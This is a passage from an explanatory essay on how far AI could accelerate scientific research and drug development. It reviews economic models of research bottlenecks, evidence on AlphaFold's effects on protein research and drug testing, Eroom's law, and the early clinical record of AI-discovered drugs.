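| All of the tasks that machines do now | 2.25 times |
| Those, plus 25% of the tasks that people do now | 4 times |
| Those, plus 50% of the tasks that people do now | 9 times |
| Those, plus 90% of the tasks that people do now | 225 times |

The main result is that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. To make progress ten times faster, AI has to take over roughly half of human research tasks, however clever it is. If it takes over 80 per cent of them, machines need to become only about ten times as productive as they are today. Benjamin Jones concludes that the millions of AI geniuses in a data centre that Amodei pictures will not make progress ten times faster if computers alone cannot do more than half of what human researchers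 do.

Amodei's virtual biologist is meant to get past that threshold by running experiments through robots and human assistants. In Jones's terms, this helps only partly, because AI takes over planning the experiments while people still have to handle the mice until robots can do it.

The 2.25 in the table is higher than the 1.5 in the drug example, although in both cases a third of the work becomes effectively instant. It is higher because Jones lets the laboratory move the budget it no longer needs for machines to the remaining tasks, which raises output by another factor of 1.5. That makes sense when the remaining work is chemistry, because more money can hire more chemists, but 1.5 is the better guide when the remaining work is waiting three years to see whether patients break bones.

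The evidence for strong complements is fairly good but indirect. An earlier study that Jones co-wrote estimated their strength in hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and the typical field was close to the harmonic mean. But that study looked at how people combine in teams, and machines may combine with people differently. Jones adds an example from his own work. Inverting a large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast.

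He expects superintelligence to speed up mathematics and software enormously, because nearly all of that work is thinking, but to speed up drug development perhaps only modestly. AI's mathematical proofs in 2026 fit the first prediction. AlphaFold so far fits the second, since *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found no sign that early drug research had moved towards the proteins whose shapes AlphaFold newly revealed.

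Some of Jones's assumptions could make his results too pessimistic or too optimistic. He holds wages and prices fixed, which is reasonable for one field but less so if AI transforms the whole economy. He also uses a fixed list of tasks, but new tools can create new work for people. The economist Bronwyn Hall cites particle physics, where computing improved radically but people still do a large share of the important tasks. Finally, the speed-ups are initial ones and would fade if discoveries became harder to make.

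The model also applies only after somebody has chosen the outcome. A field that pursued a poor proxy would move towards it 2.25 times faster, and the calculation would count this as progress. Jones says that researchers have to define the outcome and list the tasks before they can estimate anything.

Even the small numbers in his table would be important. If AI raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year, about 1.44 times as fast, living standards after 150 years would be roughly 50 times today's, rather than about 15 times at the old rate. That is a huge benefit, but it would take much longer than Amodei's decade.

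### Better drugs and faster trials

Neither the speed-up formula nor Jones's model includes the chance that a drug fails. Dwarkesh Patel raised this issue when he interviewed Amodei on the Dwarkesh Podcast, remarking that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei answered that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Patel then asked him to suppose that trials took a year, and Amodei didn't dispute the figure. Teslo attributes the one-year estimate to Amodei, although in the published transcript Patel introduced it. Her main objection is to the reasoning behind the estimate.

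Teslo argues that the exchange confuses a drug's success rate, the chance that it proves safe and effective, with the time a trial takes once it starts. That time depends on recruiting patients, satisfying regulators and waiting for the body to respond. A company that is very confident in its drug can still have to wait just as long for the result.

Osteoporosis is evidence for her argument. Researchers can test treatments unusually well in rats with their ovaries removed, and 83.7 per cent of Phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with 57.8 per cent across all diseases. The trials still last three to five years, because fractures are rare.

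A higher success rate increases the number of drugs approved. The illustration below assumes that each candidate takes the median ten years from first human trial to approval, and that candidates succeed or fail independently.

| Success rate | Candidates needed per approved drug | Chance that at least one of ten works | Time per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 65% | 10 years |
| 20% | 5 | 89% | 10 years |
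| 50% | 2 | 99.9% | 10 years |

The last column stays the same, which is Teslo's point. But the third column may matter more to patients with a disease that has no treatment. If the first ten candidates all fail, those patients have to wait for another round of trials, and a higher success rate makes ten failures much less likely. Teslo is right about the length of a single trial, but better candidates can still shorten the wait for the first drug that works.

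Amodei's argument about drugs with large effects is better than the one Teslo attacks. As a rule, a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. Recruiting patients is slow, so a smaller trial would save time. Teslo acknowledges that trials can also stop early when the benefit is overwhelming, but she does not think this could become the general solution. If a drug for a chronic disease left every patient perfectly healthy within months, as a reader who replied to her on Asimov Press imagined, nobody would need a 15-year study to see that it worked.

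Safety testing is harder to speed up this way. However well a drug works, doctors have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand. If the harm takes two years to appear, they also have to wait two years. Regulators could accept more uncertainty about safety in return for a very large benefit, but they would still have to decide whether the benefit justified the risk.

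### Why a better test can beat a bigger search

The success rate depends largely on how well companies choose candidates before trials begin. Scannell and Bosley (2016) modeled that choice in *When Quality Beats Quantity* to explain why Eroom's law, the long decline in new drugs per dollar, had held while research tools improved. After the 1980s and 1990s, a chemist could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules as before, and DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s.

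In Scannell and Bosley's model, every candidate has a score on some test, such as an experiment in mice, and a true value, which is how well it would do in the end. The two follow a bell-shaped distribution with a correlation r, which represents the test's predictive validity. The test ranks candidates perfectly when r is 1 and no better than chance when r is 0. Researchers advance the candidates that score above a threshold, and the model gives the fraction of these that would succeed.

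A simpler version shows the main effect. Suppose researchers test N candidates and advance only the one with the highest score. Its expected true value is r times the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Multiplying by r accounts for the part of a high score that comes from luck or quirks of the test and does not carry over to patients. The expected maximum is 2.51 for 100 candidates, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000. The table gives the winner's expected true value, in standard deviations above the average candidate.

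| Predictive validity (r) | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.62 | 1.93 |
| 0.65 | 1.63 | 2.11 | 2.50 |
| 0.9 | 2.26 | 2.92 | 3.47 |

With r at 0.5, testing 1,000 candidates instead of 100 raises the winner's expected value from 1.25 to 1.62. Raising r to 0.65 with only 100 candidates increases it slightly more, to 1.63. Screening 10,000 candidates with a very poor test produces a worse winner than screening 100 with a mediocre test.

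The effect can be stronger in the full model, where good candidates are rare. Over much of the range that Scannell and Bosley examined, raising r by 0.1 improved decisions more than testing ten times as many candidates. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would dismiss a difference of 0.1 in r as experimental noise, but that everyone would be impressed by a tenfold increase in testing. Company accounting may add to the problem. According to *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools* (2025), the usual way of valuing drug programmes is insensitive to the quality of the decisions made at each step, so it gives managers little reason to pay for a better test.

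An AI system that proposes more molecules raises N, while one that better predicts what will happen in patients raises r. Many announcements about AI in medicine are about the first kind. In Decoding Bio's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell argued that AI trained on data from poor biological models just produces wrong answers faster.

In the model, adding a second test can also make decisions worse if it agrees closely with the first test but poorly with patient outcomes. An AI system trained on mouse experiments and then used to confirm mouse experiments could have this effect, and the agreement would look reassuring. For similar reasons, the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) recommends that anyone using a model to support a drug's approval test it against patient outcomes as well as against other models.

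Scannell and Bosley offer a historical explanation for the decline in productivity. In the middle of the twentieth century, researchers tested some drugs in people early on. They tested few compounds and often ran their experiments badly by modern standards, but one patient's response predicts other patients' responses very well. Good tests also lead to good treatments, after which researchers no longer need those tests and move on to diseases for which the tests are poor. In *The predictive validity crisis*, Scannell and Singh (2025) still call the collapse of predictive validity in laboratory and animal models the core problem.

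That history is plausible but hard to confirm. Companies rarely know r for the tests they use, because most candidates never reach patients, and Scannell and Bosley call the validity of a new test an educated guess at best. Their model shows that a modest fall in r could have cancelled out enormous improvements in technology, but confirming that this happened would require measurements of r over several decades.

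### Could AI remove the slow steps?

These ceilings all assume that some step stays slow or that r stays low, and a sufficiently capable AI system might change both. Telescopes and sequencing machines each did one job, so other steps still held research back. A system that could do most scientific reasoning could work on whichever step was slowest, then on the next slowest, much as Amodei expects.

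In one version of Aghion and colleagues' model, productivity in physical tasks grows with machine intelligence, so a superintelligence would speed up those tasks too and the ceiling would disappear. In another version, physical productivity has a maximum that no amount of intelligence can raise. Medicine probably has steps of both kinds. Smarter planning could remove much of the idle time between trials, but it cannot make a slow side effect appear sooner.

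If AI made the laboratory stage of the 12-year programme ten times faster and also halved the eight years of trials and review, the whole programme would take 4.4 years, making it about 2.7 times faster. For the whole programme to be ten times faster with the same laboratory speed-up, trials and review together would have to take less than ten months.

Raising r may be more promising, because the earlier table suggests that even a modest improvement would help a lot. Teslo replies that r will not rise far without data from people. She says that most AI systems for drug development learn mainly from cells and animals, and that better models and better trial data can improve each other only as fast as trials run. A Phase I trial takes 28 months on average, so about four rounds of learning would fit into a decade if each had to wait for the last. Companies could run many more trials at once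 to get more data from each round, but this would not add rounds.

Her argument is strong, but r can sometimes improve without new trials, because some of the human data already exist. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted as a surrogate endpoint. One of the main obstacles was that different companies held the trial data. An AI system with access to all of it might have learned a great deal without another trial. The advances in genetics that raised r for certain cancers and rare diseases also relied on knowledge of human patients, but not all of it came from drug trials.

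It is harder to check whether r has improved without results in patients. Suppose a company believes that a new AI system has raised r from 0.5 to 0.65. By the usual statistical standards, it would need patient results for roughly 160 compounds to have a good chance of confirming the change. Alzheimer's researchers took ten years to reach a verdict on 230 compounds. The company would probably need more than 160, because companies send only their best-scoring candidates into trials, and a correlation is harder to detect when all the scores are similar.

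Researchers could check the system faster by asking it to predict the results of past trials and counting how often it is right. For this to work, companies would have to share the data from their failed trials, and the system must not have learned the results during training. The second condition is difficult to guarantee for a model trained on most of the published medical literature.

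## AlphaFold and the research that followed it

Since 1994, protein structure prediction has had a test that avoids this last difficulty. Every two years the organisers of CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, collect protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet released. Teams predict the structures, and the organisers compare the predictions with the laboratory results. No model can have learned the answers in training, because they are unpublished. AlphaFold2, the second version of Google DeepMind's system, won the 2020 contest by a wide margin, and economists have since studied what scientists did with it.

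### Why protein folding suited AI

A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape affects what the protein does in a cell and which drugs can attach to it. Scientists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but working out the shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. As a result, according to Hill and Stein, fewer than 0.1 per cent of known proteins have had their shape determined by experiment. The protein folding problem was to predict the shape from the order of the amino acids.

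Biologists had spent decades making protein structure prediction suitable for a computer, mostly without AI in mind. Since the early 1970s they have stored their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records the three-dimensional coordinates of each structure in a standard form. Since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit a structure there to publish a paper about it. The public record now includes about 130,000 distinct protein structures. Producing them again at $100,000 each would cost about $13 billion.

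CASP added a score that is roughly the percentage of a protein's amino acids that a prediction puts close enough to their true positions. The assessors treat a score of 90 as equal to experimental accuracy. Until 2016 the winning team's average rarely exceeded 40. DeepMind's first version of AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 scored nearly 90 in 2020.

Everyone also agreed that a prediction should contain one set of coordinates for each protein. Mohnen and Gans (2026) explain in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* that structural biologists also want to know how a protein moves and how it fits together with other molecules, including drugs. Neither of those questions was clearly defined as a computing problem, and AlphaFold2 mainly addressed the narrower question of coordinates, which was.

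Biologists had framed the problem well, but solving it also took a much more capable model. The archive and the contest had both existed for more than 20 years while the winning scores stayed low.

### Hassabis's criteria and cancer

Hassabis looks for three features in a scientific problem before applying AI to it: a huge number of possible answers, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. The board game Go has all three. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) put the number of possible positions at 10¹⁷⁰ and described how DeepMind's AlphaGo learned by playing against itself. The rules determine who wins, and a computer can simulate any number of games. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, list nearly the same conditions and conclude that protein folding met them. The goal of curing cancer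 fits these conditions much less well.

| Criterion | Protein folding | "Cure cancer" |
|---|---|---|
| Huge number of possible answers | Met: by one estimate, a chain of 100 amino acids could take 10⁴⁷ shapes | Met: there are countless possible drugs, doses and combinations |
| Clear measure of success | Met: the CASP score | Partly met: survival is a clear measure, but it takes years to observe and differs between cancers |
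| Plenty of data or an accurate simulator | Met: the Protein Data Bank | Not met: patient data are scattered and incomplete, and no simulator reliably predicts how a patient will respond |

Cancer researchers can define smaller problems that meet the criteria better. *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025), a review of the system's first five years, mentions AlphaProteo, a DeepMind model that designs new proteins to attach to chosen molecules, including some associated with cancer. A laboratory can measure how tightly such a protein attaches without waiting years. But tight attachment is only a proxy for what patients want, and somebody still has to choose a molecule that matters in the disease.

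The criteria describe problems that suit systems like AlphaGo and AlphaFold, and they do not rule out a more general system making progress on other problems. But Amodei's virtual biologist would have to do the groundwork for cancer that biologists had done for protein folding before DeepMind began working on it.

### A natural experiment with half a million proteins

In July 2021 DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory published 365,000 predicted structures for free, covering almost all human proteins. A year later they had published more than 200 million. Hill and Stein, two economists, used the sudden release to study how AI affects research.

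The study used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that received something new with the change in a group that did not. A simple count of papers before and after July 2021 would also have reflected other changes, including the course of the Covid-19 pandemic. The treated group was 502,791 proteins with no experimental structure before the release, for which AlphaFold supplied a shape that nobody had seen. The control group was 43,855 proteins whose structure researchers already knew, so a prediction added little. Anything that affected research on both groups by the same proportion cancels out.

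The method assumes that, without AlphaFold, research on the two groups would have grown at the same rate. The solved proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers each, depending on how one counts, so Hill and Stein compared percentage changes rather than numbers of papers. The two groups had followed similar trends from 2017 to 2020, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

Hill and Stein took the proteins and the papers about them from SwissProt, a catalogue in which trained biologists link each protein to the research that adds something new about it. Their data on early drug testing came from ChEMBL, a public database of experiments that measure how candidate drug molecules act on proteins. They used the Protein Data Bank for experimental structures and mostly tracked the field's output over time.

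### Experiments continued

Hill and Stein found no sign that AlphaFold had put many structural biologists out of work by early 2024, even though it does in minutes what took them months. Laboratories deposited structures at the same rate as before, or slightly faster, and published as many papers about them in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*. Towards the end of the period, over 60 per cent of new deposits used data collected after AlphaFold's release, so laboratories were not only finishing old projects.

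Researchers changed how they worked out protein structures after AlphaFold's release. In the most common method, X-ray crystallography, they fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and reconstruct its shape from the resulting pattern. The reconstruction is much easier if they can start from the known shape of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, somebody had to have solved that similar protein already. Where no solved protein was at all similar, just under half of structures used this shortcut before the release, and the share rose by 21 percentage points afterward. By early 2024, when researchers used the shortcut on a protein without a close solved relative and named their starting shape, it came from AlphaFold more than half the time.

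There are good scientific reasons to keep doing experiments. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 structures in which roughly a tenth of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold also tends to predict a protein's default shape, but a drug designer may need the shape it takes with a particular molecule attached. Experiments may also continue because established scientists prefer the work they are trained to do. Hill and Stein think the steady stream of papers in leading journals is some evidence against this explanation, but journal editors and reviewers often come from the same field.

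### Basic research moved towards neglected proteins

The clearest effect was on the wider study of proteins, such as what they do in cells and how they contribute to disease. Hill and Stein found that research on previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to research on solved ones, depending on how they counted papers that covered several proteins. By 2024 the relative increase was 35 to 40 per cent.

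In one version of the analysis, for every 100 papers a year that SwissProt listed before 2022, it listed about 61 a year afterwards for solved proteins and about 74 for unsolved proteins. The estimated effect is the ratio of 74 to 61, a relative increase of 22 per cent. Both groups probably fell partly because curators take time to add recent papers. This delay does not affect the result if it is the same for both groups. Because the study measures a relative change, it is evidence of a shift in attention towards unsolved proteins, but it cannot show that the total amount of protein research grew.

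Hill and Stein give an example of a predicted structure leading to new biology. Andrea Pauli's laboratory had found a protein on zebrafish eggs that is essential for fertilisation, and had spent years trying to learn how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. The prediction led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together to recognise the egg, and further experiments confirmed this.

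Hill and Stein also checked whether something other than AlphaFold could explain the shift. By 2024, papers about previously unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold about 50 per cent more often than papers about solved ones. This fits their explanation, but only about 2 per cent of the protein papers cited AlphaFold. Even if none of those papers would have existed without it, they are too few to account for the whole shift. Either many researchers used the predictions without citing them, which Hill and Stein consider possible, or something else contributed.

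DeepMind published no predictions for chains shorter than about 15 amino acids, which allowed a second check. Among short unsolved proteins, research grew much faster on those with a prediction than on those without. The estimate for 2024 ranged from a doubling to a 200-fold increase, so it supports the direction of the effect but gives almost no information about its size. The main result falls to between 7 and 17 per cent if a protein counts as solved whenever researchers knew the structure of even a fairly distant relative. There is therefore good evidence of a modest shift towards neglected proteins, but the exact percentage depends on the definitions used.

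### No detectable change in early drug testing

Hill and Stein repeated the comparison using the drug experiments in ChEMBL. They estimated that testing on previously unsolved proteins rose by 2 per cent relative to solved ones, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 22 per cent to a rise of 34 per cent.

That interval includes the 16 to 25 per cent shift in basic research, so drug testing could have shifted just as much without the study detecting it. The result does make a very large shift unlikely, such as a doubling of published tests on newly revealed proteins by 2024. The estimate is imprecise partly because drug researchers concentrate on very few proteins. Between 2017 and 2020, only about one unsolved protein in 250 had any recorded test.

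The database also omits the many tests that drug companies run themselves and never publish, as Hill and Stein acknowledge. If companies adopted AlphaFold faster than universities did, the database would understate its effect. Hill and Stein also measured which proteins researchers tested rather than how well the work went, so their results would not show whether a company had designed better molecules against a familiar protein. This limitation may matter more for AlphaFold 3, which predicts how a drug molecule attaches to a protein.

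The other major caveat is that the data end in 2024, three years after the first release, and researchers may need longer than that to establish that an obscure protein plays a part in a disease. The HIV drug saquinavir shows how long the later steps take even in an emergency. Scientists published the structure of its target in 1989, when they already knew that the virus needed this protein to reproduce. Regulators created faster procedures because of the AIDS epidemic, but the drug was still not approved until 1995. Six years after AlphaFold's release would be 2027, so the absence of approved drugs against newly revealed proteins is not yet evidence that there will be none.

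One possible explanation for the ChEMBL result is that structural biologists had already solved the structures of most proteins that drugs can usefully act on, so AlphaFold added the less useful ones. If so, the result would be permanent. Hill and Stein doubt this explanation. A US government programme estimated that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs act on only about 15 per cent of them.

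They find it more plausible that knowing a protein's shape is not enough to start a drug programme. A company also needs to know what the protein does and whether changing its activity would help patients, which takes experiments in cells and animals to find out. In the economic models' terms, AI made one input, protein structures, abundant, while a complementary input, this biological knowledge, is still scarce. Hill told Kellogg Insight, in *What happens when AI transforms a specialized field overnight*, that structure prediction is "only one piece of a very large puzzle".

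Researchers appear to be moving towards the missing knowledge. Papers linking proteins to disease were among the categories that shifted most towards previously unsolved proteins, with relative increases of at least 60 per cent by 2024. If those papers identify good biological targets, drug testing should follow, and repeating the study in a few years could detect it.

### The evaluation that DeepMind cites

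Hassabis and colleagues give a more favourable account. They write that researchers who use AlphaFold2 submit over 40 per cent more novel experimental structures, citing what they call an independent analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson wrote that analysis with support from Google DeepMind, though the Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the methods and conclusions. The support is a reason to look closely at the study, but Ampudia Vicente and Richardson are open about its weaknesses.

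Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compared researchers who had built on AlphaFold with structural biologists who had not. They counted a researcher as building on AlphaFold from the first time that person cited it. They matched the two groups on location, field, and past publications and citations, then compared how their output changed. Individual researchers who cited AlphaFold deposited 45 per cent more structures than the comparison group, and 49 per cent more first structures of a protein. For whole laboratories, the increases were 27 and 44 per cent.

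This can be true even though Hill and Stein found that the field's total output hardly changed. If a fifth of researchers adopted AlphaFold and it raised their output by 45 per cent, total output would rise by only 9 per cent, which would be easy to miss in figures that vary from quarter to quarter. Users may also have solved some proteins that other laboratories would otherwise have solved, and those gains would not have raised the total.

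A more serious problem is that researchers chose whether to use AlphaFold. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may have adopted it sooner, and matching on past publications cannot fully correct for that. Also, a biologist who is about to publish a new structure has a reason to cite AlphaFold, so the first citation may mark the start of a productive period that would have happened anyway.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson partly address the first objection by looking at researchers who adopted other leading methods. Most of these researchers showed smaller increases or none, but Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they cannot establish cause and effect. Hill and Stein's design is better suited to doing so, because no scientist had AlphaFold in mind when deciding which proteins would lack a structure in July 2021.

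DeepMind's summary is also selective about medicine. Hassabis and colleagues report that research linked to AlphaFold2 is twice as likely as typical structural biology research to be cited in a clinical article. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found this for individual papers, but they found no significant increase for the researchers or laboratories that used the tool. Nearly 41,000 papers now build directly on AlphaFold2, but by March 2025 only 267 clinical articles had cited any of them.

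The two accounts differ even on how much of the research concerns disease. Hassabis and colleagues put it at over 30 per cent of AlphaFold-related work. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, who searched for standard medical subject terms, found 9 per cent among papers that cite AlphaFold2 directly and 15 per cent among papers that cite it indirectly. The share for structural biology in general was about 24 per cent. The two accounts probably differ because they define disease research differently, but DeepMind's review does not state its definition.

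### Are laboratories solving newer proteins?

Other economists have used the Protein Data Bank to study whether AlphaFold leads experimenters to work on unfamiliar proteins or familiar ones, and their findings conflict. Mohnen and Gans compared proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence to those it predicts poorly. For proteins predicted confidently along their whole length, they estimate that deposits of structures rose by 41 per cent, and that further deposits for proteins that already had a structure rose by 64 per cent. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and a larger share of them were for close relatives of solved proteins.

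They think AlphaFold lowered the cost of more detailed experiments on well-understood proteins, such as capturing a protein in a different shape or with another molecule attached. Drug designers need this work, but structures with entirely new shapes became less common.

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion from 245,396 experimental structures in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*. They report that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2 appeared. According to Hill and Stein, Jerry Qian's 2026 working paper *AI in the Lab* supports a similar conclusion. Qian found that, within narrow classes of protein, structural biologists moved away from the proteins AlphaFold predicts best, especially when few other researchers needed the structure. Hill and Stein saw hardly any such movement in the field as a whole.

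The findings conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. Sun and colleagues followed the whole field over time, so a general trend towards novelty would appear in their data even if well-predicted proteins gained more than others. Qian compared similar proteins, while Mohnen and Gans compared proteins across the whole catalogue. These differences do not fully explain why one team found work moving towards well-predicted proteins and another found it moving away. The evidence that AlphaFold broadened research is therefore stronger for protein biology in general than for the experiments that produce new structures.

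### A narrower range of topics across science

For science as a whole, the evidence suggests that AI use narrows the range of topics studied. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and used a language model to identify those that relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But the AI papers together covered a range of topics about 5 per cent smaller than that of the other papers.

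This is consistent with Hill and Stein, because the two studies measure different kinds of breadth. Biologists can study a wider variety of proteins while a growing share of scientists choose topics where AI works well, such as protein science. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson followed chains of citations from AlphaFold2 and other leading methods in structural biology, and found that by the end of their data, nearly half of the new papers each month were linked to AlphaFold2. They warn that their results do not rule out too much concentration on problems that suit AI.

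Most scientists who want to use AI need a large dataset on their subject, which draws them to subjects that others have already studied heavily. Economists call this the streetlight effect, after the story of a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see there. DeepMind instead used data on well-studied proteins to make predictions for almost every known protein, including little-studied ones, and released them for free. Hill and Stein call this a "floodlight" effect. The effect depended on DeepMind's decision about what to predict and whom to share it with. A more accurate model available only to a few drug companies might have had a much narrower effect.

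Mohnen and Gans warn that laboratories may avoid the proteins that would most help future models. Those models will learn from the structures that laboratories deposit now, and the most useful additions may be proteins unlike any that researchers have solved. But a laboratory gains little from improving somebody else's model, so it has reason to choose an easier protein. Public funders have paid for the harder work before. From 2000 to 2017, the US Protein Structure Initiative deliberately selected proteins from large families in which nobody had solved a structure. Fewer than 3 per cent of the proteins it selected led to a structure in the Protein Data Bank, and each deposited structure cost roughly $66,000 to $138,000.

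## The record of drugs developed with AI

AlphaFold is one of many tools that have made some step of drug research much cheaper. Despite earlier tools of this kind, the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. In 2012, Jack Scannell named this trend Eroom's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law on the steady improvement of computer chips.

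Halving every nine years for sixty years amounts to a hundredfold fall, which is the figure Scannell gives in his chapter of the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science*. AI developers accept the pattern too, and OpenAI puts the fall at about 80-fold.

The number of drugs approved each year stayed between 20 and 30 until about 2010, while spending per drug kept rising. Annual approvals have roughly doubled since then, but Scannell told Decoding Bio that the number per dollar has "bumped around flat". More of the newer drugs treat rare diseases, so the average new drug has fewer eligible patients.

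Drugs per dollar is also a crude measure of benefit. A Covid-19 vaccine that protected billions of people counts the same as a cancer drug that adds a few weeks of life, and an approval from the 1960s counts the same as one today. Healthy years of life gained would be a better measure, but Scannell says nobody can calculate it with any precision.

### Why drugs became more expensive to find

Scannell and his co-authors proposed four causes in 2012, and Scannell still thinks the four are broadly right for the period up to 2010. Each cause implies a different task for AI.

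| Proposed cause | How it raised the cost of a new drug | What AI would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Good old drugs became cheap | A new drug has to beat generics, which rose from a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to over 90 per cent, so companies moved to harder diseases | Find treatments where earlier researchers failed |
| Society accepted less risk | After the thalidomide disaster, regulators required more evidence from 1962 onwards | Produce the same evidence more cheaply |
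| Companies overspent | High past profits encouraged them to add staff and projects | Replace some of that spending rather than add to it |
| Researchers overrated mass screening and molecular biology | They tested far more molecules without getting much better at picking those that help patients | Predict effects in patients more accurately |

Another possibility is that researchers are running out of things to find. Scannell thinks they are short of diseases that they can model well in the laboratory and that don't already have a good generic treatment. He doubts that they are short of molecules or biological targets, since the number of possible compounds is practically infinite and many promising proteins have no drug that targets them.

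Eroom's law is better evidence about research tools than about intelligence. If cheap generics explain much of the decline in new drugs per dollar of research spending, the easier problems are solved and the remaining ones may be where better reasoning would help. But as Scannell points out, anyone who expects AI to reverse the trend has to explain why it would succeed where DNA sequencing did not.

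In Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an investor accepts that the rising cost of trials is the main cause of the decline, yet still puts most of his effort into drug discovery. These positions are compatible because a better medicine is worth having even if it costs as much to test as a mediocre one.

### Success rates so far

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) was the first analysis of how drugs from AI-focused biotechnology companies had done in human trials. The table compares its results with the two sets of industry figures given earlier.

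| Group | Phase I pass rate | Phase II pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered drugs, Jayatunga and colleagues | 80–90% | about 40% |
| Industry, 2000–2018 model | 60% | 36% |
| Industry, 2014–2023 | 47% | 28% |

At face value, an AI-discovered drug has about a 34 per cent chance of getting through both Phase I and Phase II, compared with 22 per cent on the older industry figures and 13 per cent on the newer ones. Most of the advantage comes from Phase I, which mainly tests whether people tolerate a drug and how their bodies absorb and clear it. Jayatunga and colleagues conclude that AI is very good at designing or identifying molecules with drug-like properties, but they describe the Phase II success rate as comparable to historical averages.

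David Pearlman, who writes about AI from inside the drug industry, considers this pattern unsurprising. He argues in *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (2026) that designing a better molecule does not make the idea behind the drug more likely to be correct. A drug can be safe, reach the right organ and attach perfectly to a protein that has little to do with the disease.

The Phase I advantage may partly reflect which drugs and companies were in the sample. A start-up that works on a familiar protein already knows much about the side effects of blocking it. A start-up with only one or two drugs also has a strong reason to continue after a mediocre Phase I result, whereas a large company might drop the drug for commercial reasons and record a failure. The size of the advantage also depends on which industry figure is used for comparison, since the two differ by 13 percentage points.

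The main problem with the Phase II results is the small number of drugs. If four drugs out of ten succeeded, for example, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent, which is consistent with either no improvement or a very large one.

The newest count comes from an analysis presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. According to IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, the count was 117 AI-enabled treatments, from 63 companies, that had entered human trials. Sixty had completed Phase I and eight had completed Phase II. These figures don't update the success rates, because a drug can fail in a completed trial.

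Several prominent drugs have disappointed. Recursion's treatment for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels was safe in a mid-stage trial but showed little evidence of working, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the drug did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, 2026). Conventional drugs often fail in these ways too, so individual failures are no more informative than individual successes.

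### What counts as an AI drug

Another count puts the number of AI-designed programmes in trials at more than 173, compared with the 117 above. The counts differ because there is no agreed definition of "AI-designed". IntuitionLabs notes that FDA records do not mark drugs as AI-discovered, so any claim to the "first approved AI drug" will depend on the definition used.

AI can contribute at almost any point in a drug's development. The FDA says it has received more than 500 submissions with an AI component since 2016, according to DeepTech's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026). In some of them, companies used AI to choose a dose, analyse trial results or check manufacturing quality. Scannell says that chemists have used computer models for decades and that many people now call this older work AI too. Much of the modern industry therefore fits a loose definition of AI drug development, but too few drugs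 meet a strict one for reliable statistics.

Patents offer an earlier record than trials because companies usually file them years before they know whether a drug works. Freilich and Rai (2026) conclude in *Patents on AI-Derived Drugs* that these patents show evidence of scientific progress but also raise new legal problems. They are poor evidence of benefit, since an applicant can get a patent without completing a trial in patients. They may also be unreliable evidence of what AI did, because a US appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human being can be an inventor. A company therefore has reason to stress its chemists' role to the patent office, even when it has reason to stress AI's role to investors.

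### Rentosertib: AI chose the target and designed the molecule

Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which the lungs scar for unknown reasons and patients gradually lose the ability to breathe. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to identify the protein TNIK as the target, then used a generative model to design a molecule that blocks it.

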